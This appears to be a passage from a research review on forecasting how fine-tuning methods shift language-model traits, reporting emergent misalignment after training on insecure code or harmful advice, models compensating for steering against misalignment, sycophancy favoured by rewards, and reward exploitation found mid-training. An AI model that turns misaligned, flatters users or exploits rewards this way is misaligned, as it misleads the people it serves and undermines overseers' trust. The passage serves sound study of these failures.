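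Traits also change at different times within a single run. In models trained on insecure code, errors on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, tended to increase along with skill at the coding task, with an average correlation of 0.62. Misalignment on the sentence test had an average correlation with coding skill of only 0.07. Of the 15 runs with either problem, 5 had both. A forecast that ranks traits by how much they will rise may therefore be accurate for a short run but not for a long one.

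#### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Changing which weights train can even reverse the activation shift along a direction. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with several versions of LoRA and with full fine-tuning. LoRA's rank limits how complex the weight changes can be. As the rank rose from 1 to 64, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% to 1.3%, and the cosine between the model's overall activation shift and the misalignment direction fell from 0.17 to 0.05. With full fine-tuning, about 0.3% of answers were misaligned and the cosine was −0.10.

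The projection difference couldn't have predicted both a positive and a negative shift. However, full fine-tuning on secure code produced a similar negative shift, so the shift wasn't specific to insecure code. Full fine-tuning also doesn't prevent misalignment in general, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced a misalignment rate of 22%. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that restricted training makes the model reuse an existing misaligned character to learn unfamiliar code, while full training gives it enough freedom to learn the code separately.

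They support this by measuring how fast the original instruction-tuned model's loss on each dataset changes as its activations move along the misalignment direction. This slope corresponds to v · g in the theoretical justification for projections, before Kowal and colleagues replace the gradient with a difference in activations. It was −0.52 for insecure code and −0.37 for secure code, where a negative slope means that moving towards misalignment makes the data easier to learn. The slope is steeper for insecure code, as it should be, but secure code has about 70% of that slope and causes almost no misalignment. LoRA and full fine-tuning also start with the same slope, although they lead to different results.

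Ranking all four harmful datasets by the size of the slope gave the correct order after full fine-tuning. The table compares slope size with a language model's rating of how openly harmful each dataset is.

| Dataset | Openly harmful (rating) | Size of slope after training | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| Extreme sports | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4 |
| Risky finance | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9 |
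| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7 |

The ratings have a Spearman correlation of only 0.2 with the outcome, so reading the datasets for harm would have predicted it poorly. But the slopes come from the finished models, so they aren't forecasts. A random ranking of four datasets would also be perfect 1 time in 24.

Trying to suppress misalignment during training can increase it. In the 7-billion-parameter model, steering away from the misalignment direction during training on bad medical advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 24% to 50%. The model apparently learned to compensate for the steering and continued to do so after the steering stopped. Steering in random directions didn't have this effect.

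#### Adding the training loss to a forecast

Some recipe changes may matter mainly because they affect how well the model learns the data. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules. Runs with lower final training loss usually produced more misaligned models. On their largest set of harmful questions, loss correlated with alignment scores at 0.84. They also looked for schedules that achieved both lower loss and better alignment than another run, but on large sets of questions the alignment advantage never exceeded about 5 points out of 100.

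A developer might therefore use the projection to forecast which trait will rise, and the expected training loss to forecast how much. Nobody has yet shown that this works. It would also fail when comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, where the model that learned the insecure code more thoroughly was less misaligned.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a reward determines which ones become more likely. There are no training responses to project in advance, so the ordinary projection difference doesn't apply. A similar score can be derived from the model's answers before training. The first step pushes the model towards answers with above-average rewards and away from the others. With the same approximations as for SFT and DPO, the natural response cancels, and the score for one prompt is the covariance between reward and projection:

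S = average of (r − r̄) [v · a(x, y)]

Here r is the reward for answer y, and r̄ is the average reward for that prompt. Suppose four answers have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and projections of 3, 2, 2 and 1 on the sycophancy direction. S is then 0.25, so the reward slightly favours sycophancy. The score would work only for behaviour the model already shows some of the time. If the model discovers a new way to exploit the reward halfway through training, its early answers will show no sign of it.

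This score remains untested, and the measured effects of reinforcement learning on traits have mostly been small. Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve a model's personal advice. When the original model read the new advice, its activations stayed within about 0.3 of their starting point on all seven trait directions. Imitating human replies had caused much larger shifts. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that evil and sycophancy became harder to bring out by steering in OLMo 3, mostly because of DPO, and that reinforcement learning added little. OLMo's values also changed very little during reinforcement learning.

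In cases like these, a forecast of no change would have been nearly right. But the Olmo results come from rewards that a program can verify, so flattery does little to earn them. Rewards based on human approval are riskier, and Anthropic cites training on human feedback as one way models can become more sycophantic. A forecaster that worked for verifiable rewards would still need a separate test on rewards based on human approval.

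### The choice of test questions

Whether a forecast is right can depend on which questions are used to test the model and how the prompts are formatted. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the well-known 20% rate of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o came from eight questions that the original researchers selected after seeing the results. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions those researchers had chosen in advance. Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA model gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time when prompts were in the plain format used for its training, but 2.1% of the time in its normal chat format.

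Zhang and colleagues found that activations from before fine-tuning can partly predict the differences between questions. They projected the original model's activation on each question onto 150 random directions, squared the results and fitted a regression to the fine-tuned model's harmlessness scores, which run from 0 to 100. On questions not used to fit the regression, its typical error was 16 to 21 points, compared with 24 to 27 for always predicting the average.

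The regression learned from the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so that model had to be trained first and the result isn't quite a forecast. It also doesn't test trait directions. The regression's predictions may reflect little more than the subject of each question, since a misaligned model will give more harmful answers to questions about weapons than to questions about dinner parties. Comparing it with a regression based on text embeddings would help separate the effect of the subject from information specific to the model.

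Their other result may be more useful for forecasting. Before training, they measured how much of each test question's activation lay in the directions along which the training prompts varied most. After training, they measured how closely the question's activation shift matched the shifts on the training prompts. The overlap measured before training explained about 84% of the variance in this match at a middle layer, but only 26% at the last layer. Overlap with random directions explained about 3% at the middle layer.

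The theory predicts this if a training example shifts activations more on prompts similar to its own. The usual projection score leaves out that similarity by setting M to the identity. A forecaster could instead give more weight to training examples whose prompts resemble the test question, without waiting for the model to finish training. Zhang and colleagues measured shifts in activations here, not traits, so the weighted score would still need to be tested against a judge's ratings of the trained model.
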